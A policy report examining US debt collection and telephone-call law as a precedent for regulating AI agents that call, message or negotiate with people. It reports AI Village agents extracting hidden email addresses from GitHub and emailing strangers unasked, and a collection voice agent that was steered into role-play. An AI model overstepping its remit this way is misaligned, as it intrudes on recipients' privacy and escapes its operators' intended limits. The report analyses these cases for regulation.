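# Debt collection law as a precedent for regulating AI agents that contact people

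## The debt collection rules and the AI agents they might fit

The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act (FDCPA), a United States federal statute of 1977, limits when a debt collector may contact a person, lets that person end the contact, and bars the collector from telling most other people about the debt. Congress wrote it for a trade that worked by letter and telephone. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions with little step-by-step direction. These agents now call, message and negotiate with members of the public, and few rules protect the people they contact. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) restricts automated and artificial-voice calls in the United States, but it does not cover email. Debt collection law is worth testing as a precedent because it deals with a similar situation, in which an intermediary contacts, on someone else's behalf, a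 person who would often rather not be contacted.

### Debt collectors and the 1977 Act

When a borrower stops paying, the lender usually tries to recover the money itself. If it fails, it may hire a collector, which typically keeps a percentage of what it recovers, or sell the account at a discount to a debt buyer, which then collects for itself. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the federal rules for US debt collection, describes the usual routine in *Debt Collection Practices (Regulation F)* (2020). The collector looks for a working telephone number or address in the account file, public records and commercial databases, and sometimes asks relatives or colleagues, then contacts the person to seek payment. If the person doesn't pay, the owner of the debt may try another collector or sell the debt again, so a series of strangers can contact someone about a single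 debt for years. The CFPB counted about 7,800 collection agencies with nearly 123,000 employees. In its survey, roughly one in three consumers with a credit record reported that a creditor or collector had contacted them about a debt in collection in 2014.

Debt collection grew with consumer credit. Outstanding instalment credit rose from $43 billion in 1960 to $209 billion in October 1977, according to *Consumer Credit Protection Fair Debt Collection Practice Act* (Frazier and Tonore, 1979), a law review comment that draws on the Senate's report on the bill. Some collectors sent letters that imitated court papers or government forms. Others called debtors' employers. A collector who had lost track of a debtor might write to people with a similar name, hoping an unwary relative would reveal the address. Debtors had little recourse in court. Those who sued for libel generally had to prove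 malice, and some judges considered a collector's call to the employer a legitimate way to press for payment. Thirteen states had no debt collection law, and the Senate report judged the laws of another eleven to be of little use, which left some 80 million Americans without meaningful protection. Congress concluded that abusive collection contributed to bankruptcies, broken marriages, lost jobs and invasions of privacy. It aimed the Act mainly at hired collectors and left most lenders out.

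The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares enforcement with the CFPB, publishes the full text as *Fair Debt Collection Practices Act*. Under the Act, a collector must contact people only at convenient times and places, stop contacting anyone who asks it to in writing, and discuss the debt with almost no one else. It may not harass anyone, make false statements or use unfair means to get paid. It must disclose that it is a debt collector. Within five days of first contact, it must also send a written notice of the amount owed and the creditor's name, unless the first message included this information or the person has already paid. If the person disputes the debt in writing within thirty days, the collector must pause collection until it has obtained verification and sent it to the person. A person can sue a collector that breaks any of these rules and recover actual losses, up to $1,000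 more at the court's discretion, and legal costs.

### Regulation F and the move to texts and email

Congress amended the Act only lightly over the next three decades. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Fair Debt Collection Practices Act* (2022), a short history by a consumer group, lists the changes: in 1986 Congress extended the Act to lawyers who collect for clients, in 1996 it added to the required disclosures, and in 2006 it exempted certain bad-cheque programmes. None of these changes dealt with new technology. The 1977 definition of a communication already covered text messages, because it included conveying information about a debt "through any medium". But the statute did not cover how a person could turn off emails, or what a collector could safely leave in a voicemail that someone else might play. Courts disagreed about several of its provisions.

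For most of that time no agency had the power to settle such questions. *Fair Debt Collection Practices Act* (2023), a manual for bank examiners from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), traces how that changed. The FTC's original Regulation F covered only how states could apply for exemption from the Act. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the financial reform law that created the CFPB, gave it authority over Regulation F and let it write substantive rules. The CFPB asked for public comment in 2013, proposed a rule in May 2019, received more than 14,000 comments, and published the main final rule in November 2020. When the agency announced the rule, its director wrote that collectors and consumers had been "trapped in a time warp". The present Regulation F took effect on 30 November 2021.

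Regulation F lets collectors use email and texts, but each message must include a simple way to opt out of further messages to that address or number. A person can also refuse a whole medium, such as email, while still accepting calls. With some exceptions, a collector may not write to an email address that it knows an employer provided, and it may not post about a debt on social media where the person's contacts could see. More than seven calls about a debt within seven days are presumed to be harassment unless the collector shows otherwise. The rule also covers an "attempt to communicate", which the FDIC explains as any act to initiate contact about a debt, so many of the limits apply even to a call that nobody answers.

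This history offers some encouragement to anyone who hopes to apply the old duties to AI. The CFPB showed that an agency can extend a contact rule from letters to text messages without rewriting the underlying duty, but it did so for the same businesses pursuing the same kind of debt. An AI agent may change who makes contact and why, which the CFPB never had to address.

The contact rules look stable for now. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases 2026 Regulatory Agenda Detailing Planned Rulemakings* (2026), the agenda released in July 2026 is largely deregulatory, and its only debt collection item concerns which collectors are large enough for the CFPB to supervise.

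### Who is involved when an AI agent makes contact

This report uses five terms for the parties involved. The principal is the person or organisation that an agent, human or AI, acts for. The operator sets up and runs an AI agent, and is often but not always the principal. The developer makes the AI model or agent software that the operator uses. The recipient is the person the agent contacts, called the "consumer" in debt collection law. A bystander is anyone other than the recipient who may learn of the contact, such as a relative or an employer.

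The last two terms replace "third party", a phrase that debt law and agency law use for different people. Suppose a bank hires a collector, the collector telephones a borrower, and the borrower's brother answers. The U.S. Code's *Communication in connection with debt collection* restricts what the collector may tell the brother, who is a third party under its heading "Communication with third parties". (A spouse would not be, since the section counts the borrower's spouse as the consumer.) In agency law, the general law on people who act for others, the bank is the principal, the collector is its agent, and the third party is the outsider the agent deals with, in this case the borrower. The industry also calls the hired collector a "third-party debt collector". In the terms above, the borrower is the recipient and the brother is a bystander.

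### Three types of AI agent

A company agent contacts the company's own customers, perhaps to confirm a delivery or chase an unpaid bill. The company is the principal and usually the operator, while the software may come from a developer with many such clients. Debt collection is the closest current example, since lenders and collection agencies already use AI voice agents to call borrowers about overdue accounts. But the FDCPA generally does not cover a lender that collects its own loans in its own name. If the same software made identical calls for a lender and a hired collector, the borrower could have rights under the Act against the collector but not the lender.

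A personal assistant contacts businesses or individuals for its user. Google offers one in the United States. A user searches for a product "near me", asks Google to check local stock and answers a few questions about the item, and Google then phones nearby shops (Google, 2025). Google has worked on such calls for years, and Google Research's *How Google Duplex evolved to also call businesses for you in Gemini* links the version in Gemini, Google's AI assistant, to an earlier calling system named Duplex. On Pixel 11 phones, Gemini can now call businesses for the owner through a feature named Call for Me. Schenck and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Forget booking restaurant reservations*, reported signs that Google may extend the feature to friends and family, so that Gemini could pass on news or ask them a question and report the answer. The user is the principal in all of these calls, and Google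 is at least arguably the operator because it runs the system that places them.

A loosely directed agent pursues a broad goal and chooses whom to contact. The best-documented case comes from AI Village, a project in which the non-profit Sage gives several AI agents computers, a group chat and a shared goal. The programmer Simon Willison traced the incident on his blog and found that the goal for Christmas Day 2025 was "Do random acts of kindness." The agents pursued it by emailing strangers, including Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, who was furious. One agent had worked out how to extract programmers' email addresses from the code-sharing site GitHub even when their profiles hid them, according to the project's log on the website AI Digest. The day's tally was 157 acts, with one confirmed positive reply. Guido van Rossum, who created the Python language, replied only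 "Stop." Another programmer, Dan Abramov, told the agents that they were spamming people and asked them to confirm that they had discussed it.

Sage's director, Adam Binksmith, acknowledged that Pike had "a strong negative experience" but defended the value of watching how agents pursue open-ended goals, according to Gizmodo's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agents Unsolicited Act of Kindness*. Sage was clearly the operator. It is harder to say whether Sage was also the principal, as a bank is for its debt collector, because the goal it set named no recipients and did not mention email.

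### The four parts of a contact rule

Any rule about contacting people has to specify whom it binds, what triggers it, what it forbids and who can enforce it. The FDCPA's limit on contact hours is a simple example.

| Part of the rule | The FDCPA's limit on hours | What an AI agent may change |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Businesses that mainly collect debts, or regularly collect them for others | Principal, operator and developer may be three separate parties |
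| What triggers it | Communicating with a consumer to collect a personal or household debt | There may be no debt, and the purpose may be unclear |
| What it forbids | Contact before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m. at the recipient's location, unless the collector has consent or knows that other hours suit | Very little, since software can check the local time |
| Who can enforce it | The recipient, by lawsuit, and government agencies | The recipient may not know whom to sue |

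A precedent can apply to some of these parts and not others. Van Rossum's reply to AI Village would work as a stop notice, meaning a recipient's statement that contact must end. The FDCPA didn't protect him, though, because the Act applies only to debts and he owed none, and because Sage is not a debt collector. A legislature that wanted to protect people in his position could copy the Act's prohibition on further contact almost word for word, but it would have to write a new trigger and a new list of who is bound.

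Identifying a defendant is less of an obstacle with Google's calls to shops, because the shop has a well-known company to complain to. But the FDCPA defines a consumer as a natural person who owes or allegedly owes a debt, and a shop asked about its stock isn't a natural person and isn't being called about a debt. A rule that dropped the debt requirement but still covered only natural persons would exclude the shop, though it would cover the user's mother if Gemini began calling her.

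The duties in the 1977 Act differ in whom they protect and whom they bind. The right to stop contact belongs to the consumer, whereas the ban on harassment protects "any person". Under one section, anyone who designs and supplies a form knowing that a creditor will use it to make a debtor falsely believe that an outside collector is involved is liable as if they were a debt collector. Congress was willing, at least in that one case, to hold the maker of a tool responsible along with the business that used it.

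## Why Congress regulated hired collectors, and whether its reasons reach AI agents

The Act binds hired collectors but leaves out most lenders that collect their own loans. How far it can serve as a model for regulating AI agents depends on whether Congress's reasons for that distinction still apply when an agent acts for a bank, a private user or an operator nobody can identify.

### Who counts as a debt collector

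Section 1692a(6) of the U.S. Code defines a debt collector in two main ways. The first covers anyone who runs a business whose "principal purpose" is collecting debts. The second covers anyone who regularly collects debts "owed or due or asserted to be owed or due another", so a law firm that mostly drafts wills can be a debt collector if it regularly chases unpaid bills for clients.

Congress then excluded several groups. An employee of a creditor is not a debt collector while collecting in the creditor's name. The creditor usually falls outside both parts of the definition, because it is collecting its own money and its main business is lending or selling something. Other exclusions cover government employees doing their official duties, people who deliver court papers, non-profit credit counsellors, and affiliates that collect only for companies in the same corporate group and whose main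 business is not collection. A company that takes over a loan before the borrower defaults also falls outside the Act, which exempts the firms that handle routine mortgage payments.

A creditor loses its exemption if it collects under a name that suggests an outsider is involved. If a furniture shop wrote to late-paying customers as "National Recovery Bureau", it would take on the duties of a hired collector even though its own staff sent the letters. The same would presumably happen to a bank whose AI agent contacted borrowers under the name of an invented agency.

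### Debt buyers and the *Henson* decision

This definition is an awkward fit for debt buying, which barely existed as a business in 1977. *An Argument for Regulating Debt Buyers* (Deitch, 2018) traces the trade in defaulted consumer debt to the savings and loan crisis of the late 1980s and early 1990s, when the FDIC took over loans from failed lenders and sold them to private buyers. In 2009, an estimated 450 debt buyers bought $100 billion of distressed loans. Debt buyers pay an average of about four cents for each dollar of debt and keep whatever they recover.

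The leading case on the status of debt buyers is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Henson v. Santander Consumer USA Inc* (2017). Ricky Henson and three other borrowers had defaulted on car loans from CitiFinancial Auto, and Santander bought their debts in a $3.55 billion deal. According to their complaint, CitiFinancial later waived the balances in a settlement, but Santander kept demanding money, and one borrower made several payments although he owed nothing.

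The legal question was whether Santander was collecting debts "owed another". The borrowers argued that the phrase could include debts once owed to CitiFinancial, but the Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Gorsuch reasoned that a past participle often describes a present state, as in burnt toast, and that "a debt owed to Steve" means a debt that Steve still owns. On this reading, the test is whether a company collects for itself or for someone else, regardless of how it came to own the debt.

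The borrowers also argued that Congress would have covered debt buyers if it had foreseen them. The Court refused to guess, and left any change to Congress. It did not decide whether a debt buyer could qualify under the "principal purpose" part of the definition, a gap that the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, emphasises in NCLC's *FDCPA Coverage of Debt Buyers*. Deitch doubted that this would help many borrowers, because most debt buyers have other business as well; one of the largest also processes tax payments for local governments. The FDIC's manual for bank examiners does count a company as a debt collector if its main business is collecting debts it has bought. Its examples show how much can depend on facts that a borrower has no way of seeing:

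| Who contacts the borrower | Debt collector under the Act? |
|---|---|
| An agency that regularly collects for lenders | Yes |
| A lender collecting its own loans in its own name | No |
| A lender collecting its own loans under a name that suggests an outside collector | Yes |
| A company whose main business is collecting debts it has bought | Yes |
| A company that buys and collects defaulted debts, but has a different main business and does not collect for others | No |
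| A loan servicer that regularly takes on loans already in default | Yes, for those loans |

*Henson* is a warning to anyone drafting a rule for AI agents. A rule that covered only agents acting "for another" would be simple to state, but a company could escape it by buying the list of people to contact, or the debts or claims behind the list, and running the agent on its own behalf. The U.S. Supreme Court remarked that it is "hardly unknown for new business models to emerge in response to regulation".

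### The argument for regulating hired collectors

Congress's reasons appear in the findings at the start of the Act and in Senate Report No. 95-382, the committee report on the bill. The industry was already large. According to figures Frazier and Tonore quote from the report, it had more than 5,000 agencies, with an average of eight employees each, and they received over $5 billion in debts to collect in a year. A trade association representing about half of the independent collectors reported that its members had contacted eight million people in 1976.

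Deitch describes why the committee expected more abuse from these agencies than from lenders. An agency kept part of what it recovered, which gave it a reason to collect "by any means". Lenders needed to keep their customers' good will, but a hired collector would probably never deal with the borrower again. The CFPB's *Small Business Review Panel for Debt Collector and Debt Buyer Rulemaking* (2016) adds that people choose a lender for its name and terms, not for whoever might collect the debt years later. After a default, they must deal with whichever collector the owner of the debt has picked. The Congressional Research Service's *The Debt Collection Market and Selected Policy Issues* (2020) likewise notes that consumers cannot switch to another collector.

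The whole argument rests on four premises:

1. A hired collector earns more by recovering more, so it gains from pressing hard.
2. It expects no later dealings with the borrower, so a bad reputation among borrowers costs it little.
3. The borrower cannot switch to a different collector.
4. Existing law neither deters abuse nor compensates for it.

Congress concluded that hired collectors needed special rules and that most lenders did not. Its reasons concern incentives that are not specific to debt, so they would justify similar rules for an AI agent wherever the same incentives exist.

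### Pay and reputation

Collection agencies still work largely on commission. Patrick McKenzie, who writes the finance newsletter Bits about Money, puts the usual fee at 15 to 30 per cent of the debt. An AI agent earns nothing, so any pressure to collect has to come from the people who build or run it. A software company has the same incentive as a collection agency if a lender pays it a share of what its voice agent recovers. A bank that runs its own agent pays no commission, but it may still adjust the agent's instructions to collect as much money as possible.

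A personal AI assistant that asks a shop about its stock has little reason to badger anyone, though one pursuing a refund for its user might. A commission can make unwanted contact worse, but AI agents can produce plenty of it without one. For example, nobody stood to earn anything from the emails that AI Village's agents sent to programmers on Christmas Day.

Kolt (2025) warns in *Governing AI Agents* that the usual ways of controlling human agents, including incentive design, may not work on AI agents. A fine for breaking a contact rule therefore has to fall on someone who can change what the software does, usually the operator.

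Reputation separates the three types of AI agent more sharply. A borrower who gets a rude call from a bank's own agent will blame the bank, which hurts the bank's reputation. Deitch cites a 2015 study by Viktar Fedaseyeu and Robert Hunt of consumer complaints, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, which suggests that concern for reputation leads creditors to collect less harshly than hired collectors do. Part of the difference may be due to timing, since creditors usually handle an account in its first months, when a reminder may be enough.

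Companies can also avoid being associated with how their customers are treated. In Bits about Money, McKenzie describes brokers and contracts that insulate banks from the conduct of the firms that buy debts from them, and suggests that retailers whose brands appear on credit cards may forbid the issuing bank to mention them in collection. A company could similarly distance itself from an AI agent by having an obscure contractor run it under another name. The company's reputation restrains the agent only if the people the agent contacts can connect it to the company.

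A personal assistant mostly puts at risk the reputation of the company running the service. A shop that gets too many stock enquiries from Google's system will be annoyed with Google, and probably won't know which user asked. Google has reason to care, since it needs shops to keep answering. If Gemini begins calling friends and family, the user's own relationships will be at stake, and concern for them is likely to restrain the user better than any statute could.

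Operators of loosely directed agents vary most in how much their reputation restrains them. Sage ran AI Village openly, so when Rob Pike complained, people knew whom to criticise and its director responded. An operator who runs an agent from a disposable email account can ignore complaints, abandon the account and open another within minutes. Even the collection agencies that Congress had in mind in 1977 were easier to restrain, because they needed lenders to keep hiring them. The Senate's argument about reputation therefore applies most strongly to such operators, but the Act's definition would miss them because they may have no client and no debts to collect.

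*Henson* shows the same weakness in the definition. Santander argued that it had every reason to treat borrowers well because it hoped to sell them more car loans. The Court asked whether Santander was really more likely to behave badly than CitiFinancial, another large financial institution, which had sold it the debts. It is easy to check whether a business collects for itself or for a client, but that is only a rough guide to whether the business expects to deal with the borrower again.

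### Whether the recipient has a choice

Many of the people collectors contact have no connection with the creditor. The CFPB handled more than 85,000 complaints about debt collection in 2015. In 40 per cent of them, consumers said they were being pursued for a debt they did not owe, and 63 per cent of that group said the debt belonged to someone else. So about a quarter of all the complaints came from people who said they had never owed the money, and who could not have avoided the collector by choosing a better lender.

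The programmers whom AI Village's agents emailed also had no account to close or supplier to change. A company's existing customers have more choice, at least when the agent is confirming a delivery or offering an upgrade, because they can shop elsewhere next time if they dislike the calls. A borrower in arrears has less choice, because moving to another bank does not cancel the debt.

A shop that receives calls from an AI personal assistant has limited choice. It can refuse to answer questions from software, but it risks losing a sale, and it cannot choose which company's assistant its customers use. Lack of choice is therefore a better reason to protect strangers than to protect a company's existing customers, and it applies whether or not the agent is acting for a client.

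### Whether existing law is enough

Congress declared in its findings, in the U.S. Code's *Debt Collection Practices*, that existing laws were "inadequate to protect consumers". Weak enforcement was part of the problem. Deitch notes that many state laws gave people no right to sue, and that the FTC could bring too few cases to change behaviour across the industry.

Lenders face more law now than in 1977. The Dodd-Frank Act bars unfair, deceptive and abusive practices in consumer finance, and the CFPB applies that ban to creditors collecting their own debts as well as to hired collectors. A bank's AI agent is therefore already subject to a general federal standard. But that standard is vaguer than the FDCPA and doesn't specify how late a lender may call.

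People contacted for reasons unrelated to money have much less protection. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, the federal law on marketing email, applies mainly to commercial messages, so it probably didn't cover AI Village's emails, which offered thanks and praise. But Congress acted in 1977 on what it called "abundant evidence" of abuse by many collectors, and there is much less evidence about loosely directed agents. That is a reason to begin with duties that operators can easily meet, such as obeying a request to stop.

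Congress also found in the Act that collectors could collect debts effectively without abuse, so a ban on abuse would not stop legitimate collection. Similar reasoning could apply to companies' AI agents, since an agent that calls at reasonable hours and stops when asked can still confirm a delivery. Another stated purpose of the Act was to ensure that collectors who behaved well were "not competitively disadvantaged". That concern applies to companies that use agents to sell or collect, because a company that limits its agent's calls may lose business to one that doesn't. It doesn't obviously apply to a person who asks an assistant to check whether a shop has a lamp in stock.

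### Whether an AI agent is a "person"

Only a "person" can be a debt collector. The nearest thing to an official answer on whether software could qualify is Regulation F's definition of a person, which includes natural persons, corporations, companies, associations, firms, partnerships, societies and joint stock companies. The word "includes" leaves some room for additions, but everything on the list is a human or an organisation. The statute also defines a debt collector as a person "who uses any instrumentality of interstate commerce", such as the telephone network, in the business of collecting. Under that wording, an AI agent seems more like a tool the collector uses than like the collector.

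Treating an AI agent as a person would have a strange result. If a bank used an agent to call overdue borrowers, the agent would be regularly collecting debts owed to another, namely the bank. The exclusion for a creditor's own staff covers only an "officer or employee", and software is neither in any ordinary sense. The agent would therefore be a debt collector, while a bank employee reading out the same words would not be. Congress could choose to regulate automated calls more strictly than human ones, but it is hard to believe that it did so unintentionally in 1977.

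Kolt traces the scholarly debate on the wider question to a 1992 article by Lawrence Solum on whether AI systems could be legal persons. Kolt quotes the standard definition of agency from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law. It requires one person to agree that another will act on their behalf, and the other to consent. Software cannot easily meet that definition. Kolt still finds agency law useful for analysing what can go wrong when people delegate tasks to AI, and lists liability for harm among the unanswered questions.

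Contact rules should treat the agent as its operator's tool and place the duties on the operator. This is harder where a rule depends on intent. The U.S. Code bars a collector from calling repeatedly "with intent to annoy, abuse, or harass", and an operator could argue that it had no such intent and that the software kept calling on its own. But the general ban on harassment covers any conduct whose "natural consequence" is to harass, oppress or abuse, so a court can apply it to an AI agent's calls without deciding what the agent or anyone else intended.

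If the agent is treated as a tool, it also matters who operates it. A bank that licenses voice software and runs it in its own name is probably still a creditor. A contractor that runs the software for several banks, and decides whom to call and when, looks much more like a business that regularly collects debts for others. Many arrangements will fall between these two, though the calls will sound the same to borrowers.

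### Whether to exempt principals who make contact themselves

A rule for AI agents that copied the creditor exclusion would exempt a company using an agent to contact people on its own behalf. One objection to copying it is that the exclusion owes as much to politics as to principle. The House passed the bill by 199 votes to 198, according to Voteview's *95th Congress > House > Vote 106*, and the U.S. Supreme Court observed in *Henson* that the limits written into a statute are "often the price of passage". A later legislature need not accept the same compromise. Lenders also have not always justified the Senate's confidence in them, since CFPB examiners have found creditors violating the Dodd-Frank Act while collecting their own debts.

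Some states never limited their rules to hired collectors. The federal Act, as passed in 1977, allows states to give consumers greater protection. California's Rosenthal Act, also from 1977, covers anyone who regularly collects consumer debts in the ordinary course of business, whether for themselves or for others. Texas law also covers creditors, and New York City's rules, which include a weekly cap on contacts, can also apply to them.

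Defenders of the exclusion can reply that narrow coverage made strict duties acceptable. If the bill had covered every bank, shop and hospital that sends reminders, those businesses would have had good reason to oppose it or demand weaker rules. Many in the collection industry supported the actual bill, according to the FTC. The one-vote margin suggests that it had little support to spare. But the bill was already aimed at "independent debt collectors", in the words of Voteview's summary, so the vote is not evidence of how a broader version would have fared. A federal appeals court held in 1987, in a ruling reproduced by Leagle, that limiting the Act to independent collectors does not violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

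California's experience weakens this reply but does not refute it. The state now requires creditors to follow most of the federal rules, but excuses them from sending the written notice about the debt and from disclosing that they are debt collectors. The legislature was able to impose fairly strict duties on creditors as well as hired collectors once it dropped the ones that made little sense for a lender writing to its own customer.

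A rule for AI agents could vary its coverage in the same way. Every operator could have to honour a stop notice, including a bank that contacts its own borrowers, because keeping a list of people not to contact is easy and the recipient benefits whoever is calling. Fuller duties to explain who is calling and why could apply when an agent contacts strangers or uses a name the recipient would not recognise. Private individuals need different treatment. If a man asks Gemini to ring his mother, he is the principal, but it would be unreasonable to make him keep records like a collection agency. Google runs the calling system and is much better placed to make it stop.

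## AI agents that already collect debts

When a collection agency uses an AI voice agent, the FDCPA applies to the calls in full, so debt collection is the best place to see how the old rules work when applied to AI agents.

Altur, a start-up that provides AI agents for call centres, places more than 2.5 million debt calls a month, according to Futurism's summary of a May 2026 WIRED report. Altur's co-founder told WIRED that debt collectors were among his industry's "best early adopters". According to an earlier Futurism article, Skit.AI's voice agent made millions of collection calls a week. Skit.AI told potential customers that agencies struggle to find skilled collectors, whereas software can take on more calls at once.

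### The call from "Eve"

One WIRED interviewee, identified as Ben, described a call from "Eve", a voice agent used by ProCollect, about $266 from a dispute with a former landlord. Ben had already settled the dispute. Eve asked whether he wanted to pay by card or bank transfer and would not connect him to a human. Ben began testing the software's limits and eventually drew it into a faintly sexual role-play in which he was "just a little guy" and his debt was a giantess. After a few minutes the call passed to a human, who confirmed that he had settled the debt.

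The error about the settlement matters more than the role-play that made the story memorable. An employee could confirm the settlement during the call, so ProCollect apparently had the information, and Eve either lacked access to it or did not use it. Futurism blames such mistakes on data that passes from the original creditor through a series of buyers. Human collectors work from the same poor records, but they can at least listen to an objection and look into it.

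If ProCollect was collecting for the landlord, the Act applied to it as a hired collector. Asking Ben for money he no longer owed could count as a false statement about the debt, although collectors have a defence for genuine errors they took reasonable precautions to avoid. The duty to pause collection and verify the debt would not have helped him during the call, because it applies only to written disputes. In 1977 a letter was the practical way to prove that someone had objected. A voice agent can keep a recording or transcript of every objection, so a rule for AI agents could reasonably give spoken disputes the same effect as written ones.

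Ben's case shows that an agent can be fluent enough to improvise and still be unable to deal with one of the most common replies to a debt collector, "I've already paid." It doesn't show how often this happens.

### What telephone law adds

The FDCPA lets a collector make contact without asking first, but the TCPA requires anyone who calls a mobile or home number using an artificial or prerecorded voice to have the prior express consent of the person called, except in an emergency or where an exemption applies. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the TCPA, restates this requirement in a draft order, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026).

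Congress passed the TCPA long before software could hold a conversation, so there was some doubt whether an AI voice was "artificial" under the statute. In January 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call that imitated President Biden's voice and suggested they skip the state's primary. The next month the FCC unanimously ruled that AI-generated voices are artificial, as Public Citizen's *FCC Bans Deepfake Robocalls But Can’t Solve the Larger Problem* reported. Despite the word "Bans" in that title, a company may still use an AI voice to call people who have consented, because the ruling only interpreted the existing statute. Federal trial courts may also disagree with the FCC, since the U.S. Supreme Court held in 2025 that they can interpret the TCPA for themselves.

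Most borrowers consent to automated calls without noticing, because the FCC decided in 2008 that a person who gives a lender a mobile number on a credit application has agreed to calls about that debt. This is one reason collectors can lawfully make so many automated calls. But the consent generally has to come from the number's current user. Someone who now has a borrower's old number has not consented, and can sue for $500 for each unlawful call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. Under the FDCPA, by contrast, the extra award of up to $1,000 does not increase with the number of calls.

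The TCPA also covers callers that the FDCPA leaves out, because it depends on the technology used rather than the purpose of the call. A bank that uses an AI voice to collect its own loans needs consent, even though it is not a debt collector under the FDCPA. If Gemini called a user's mother on her mobile, the rule would seem to require her consent too. A call to a shop's landline would usually fall outside the rule, as would the emails that AI Village's agents sent to programmers.

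When a rule applies only to certain technology, companies have a reason to change the technology they use. The TCPA also restricts calls and texts from an autodialer, a system that dials numbers automatically. In May 2026 Joe Shields asked the FCC to rule that a texting system is still an autodialer if a person's only job is to click "send" on thousands of messages an hour. The FCC invited comments in *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026). Having a person click a button might free an AI agent that sends texts from the consent rule, but it would not free a voice agent, because the artificial voice is enough to trigger the rule.

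The FCC most recently changed how people withdraw consent to automated calls. A rule it adopted in 2024 would have made a request to stop one kind of automated call apply to every kind from that caller, but the agency postponed that part until January 2027 and then replaced it. Under the new version, a customer can stop payment reminders and still receive fraud alerts, and callers may designate a single method for opting out. The change took effect on 25 November 2026, according to *The FCC Rewrote Its Robocall Rules Before They Ever Took Effect* (Gayed, 2026).

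Both consumer groups and banks supported narrower opt-outs, and some businesses told the FCC that staff had to process unusual requests by hand. The manual-processing argument is weak for a company with a conversational voice agent, because software that can discuss a repayment plan can also recognise "please don't call me again". But if the company has designated a web page as the only way to opt out, saying those words to the agent may not withdraw consent under the TCPA.

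### The petition to exempt political calls

On 31 August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative economic policy group, asked the FCC to drop the consent requirement for non-commercial political calls to mobile phones, including calls in an AI-generated voice. According to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026), the group proposed the same conditions that already apply to such calls to home landlines. A caller could ring the same line no more than three times in 30 days, and would have to provide an automated opt-out and keep its own do-not-call list.

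The Club for Growth argued that the current rules stifle political speech and that AI callers could reach more voters in more languages (Swenson, 2026, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*). The group also noted that the FCC already exempts some calls about package deliveries and bank accounts. Opponents feared a rush of deceptive calls just before the November midterm elections. FCC Commissioner Anna Gomez warned of "chaos and deception so close to Election Day". The petition was still pending when The Dispute Index updated its account on 20 October, and the FCC does not appear to have ruled since.

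The petition would not change the rules for debt calls, but it would replace prior consent for the calls it covers with a limit on calls and a right to opt out, which is close to how the FDCPA and Regulation F already treat collectors. In *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (National Consumer Law Center), Rouzer (2026) objects that the limit would mean little because so many committees, campaigns and non-profits could each use their full allowance. Twenty groups could together make sixty calls to one phone in a month without breaking the rule.

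A limit for each caller works better in debt collection than it would for AI agents, because usually only one collector pursues a given debt at a time. Many AI agents, like many political campaigns, can contact the same person. A well-known programmer could receive one polite email from each of a thousand unconnected agents, and every operator would be within its limit. Debt rules extended to loosely directed agents will need some protection against the total number of messages, such as a shared list of people who do not want to hear from any agent.

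### How well AI callers collect

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides strong evidence on whether AI callers get people to pay. The researchers analysed more than 22 million cases that entered collection at a Chinese online consumer lender between April 2021 and late 2022. The lender had about ten million active users, most under 30, and had introduced AI callers in 2018 to handle a growing number of cases and reduce labour costs.

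These AI callers predate current language models. They followed a script and spoke in a voice that was easy to recognise as synthetic. The software confirmed the borrower's name, stated the amount overdue and usually asked for payment within two hours. It then sorted the reply into one of seven types, such as a promise to pay, a request for more time or a claim to have paid already, and responded accordingly. If the borrower was short of cash, it might suggest borrowing from family or friends.

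The researchers compared AI and human callers in two ways. The first, a regression discontinuity design, used the lender's rule for small debts. Nearly all debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less of remaining principal stayed with AI callers permanently, while human callers took over larger debts by the sixth day after the missed payment. Someone who owes 299 yuan is much like someone who owes 301, so a sudden difference in repayment at the cutoff is probably due to the callers.

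The second was a randomised experiment on larger debts. Each month the lender set aside a random 10 per cent of borrowers who had fallen behind for the second time. AI callers handled half of them from the second day to the fifth, and then human callers took over. Human callers handled the other half throughout.

In both comparisons the researchers added up what borrowers had repaid, discounted later payments, and expressed the total as a share of the amount originally overdue. Borrowers assigned to AI callers repaid less at every stage:

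| Days after the missed payment | Small debts: shortfall with permanent AI callers | Randomised debts: shortfall after AI callers on days 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points | Not given here |
| 5 | Not given here | 12 points |
| 10 | Not given here | 2 points |
| 30 | 9 points | 0.8 points |
| 360 | About 5 points | Slightly under 0.8 points |

The small-debt comparison is imperfect. About 80 per cent of the debts just above the cutoff also began with AI callers, so the early gap looks smaller than it would against human callers alone. But human callers rang borrowers two to four times as often as the software did during the first 25 days, so some of the gap may reflect the number of calls rather than persuasion. The gap was also larger for borrowers with poor credit scores, perhaps because those with good scores needed only a reminder, which software can deliver well.

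Call numbers were closer in the randomised experiment, but AI callers still did much worse than human callers. To remove the effect of extra calls, Choi and colleagues looked at the first call each borrower answered on the first day of contact. Borrowers who spoke to an AI caller were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay and 18 points less likely to pay that day. They were also less likely to keep the promises they made. The researchers suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine. If so, requiring AI callers to disclose that they are AI could also affect how much they collect.

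Human callers took over from the AI on day six, but a small gap remained after a month and never fully closed over the following eleven months. Borrowers whom an AI had called were also one to two percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next twelve payments. A first call from an inexperienced employee had no such lasting effect.

When borrowers miss later payments, the lender loses money but a hired collector does not, so Congress's 1977 reasoning about reputation seems to apply to AI callers too.

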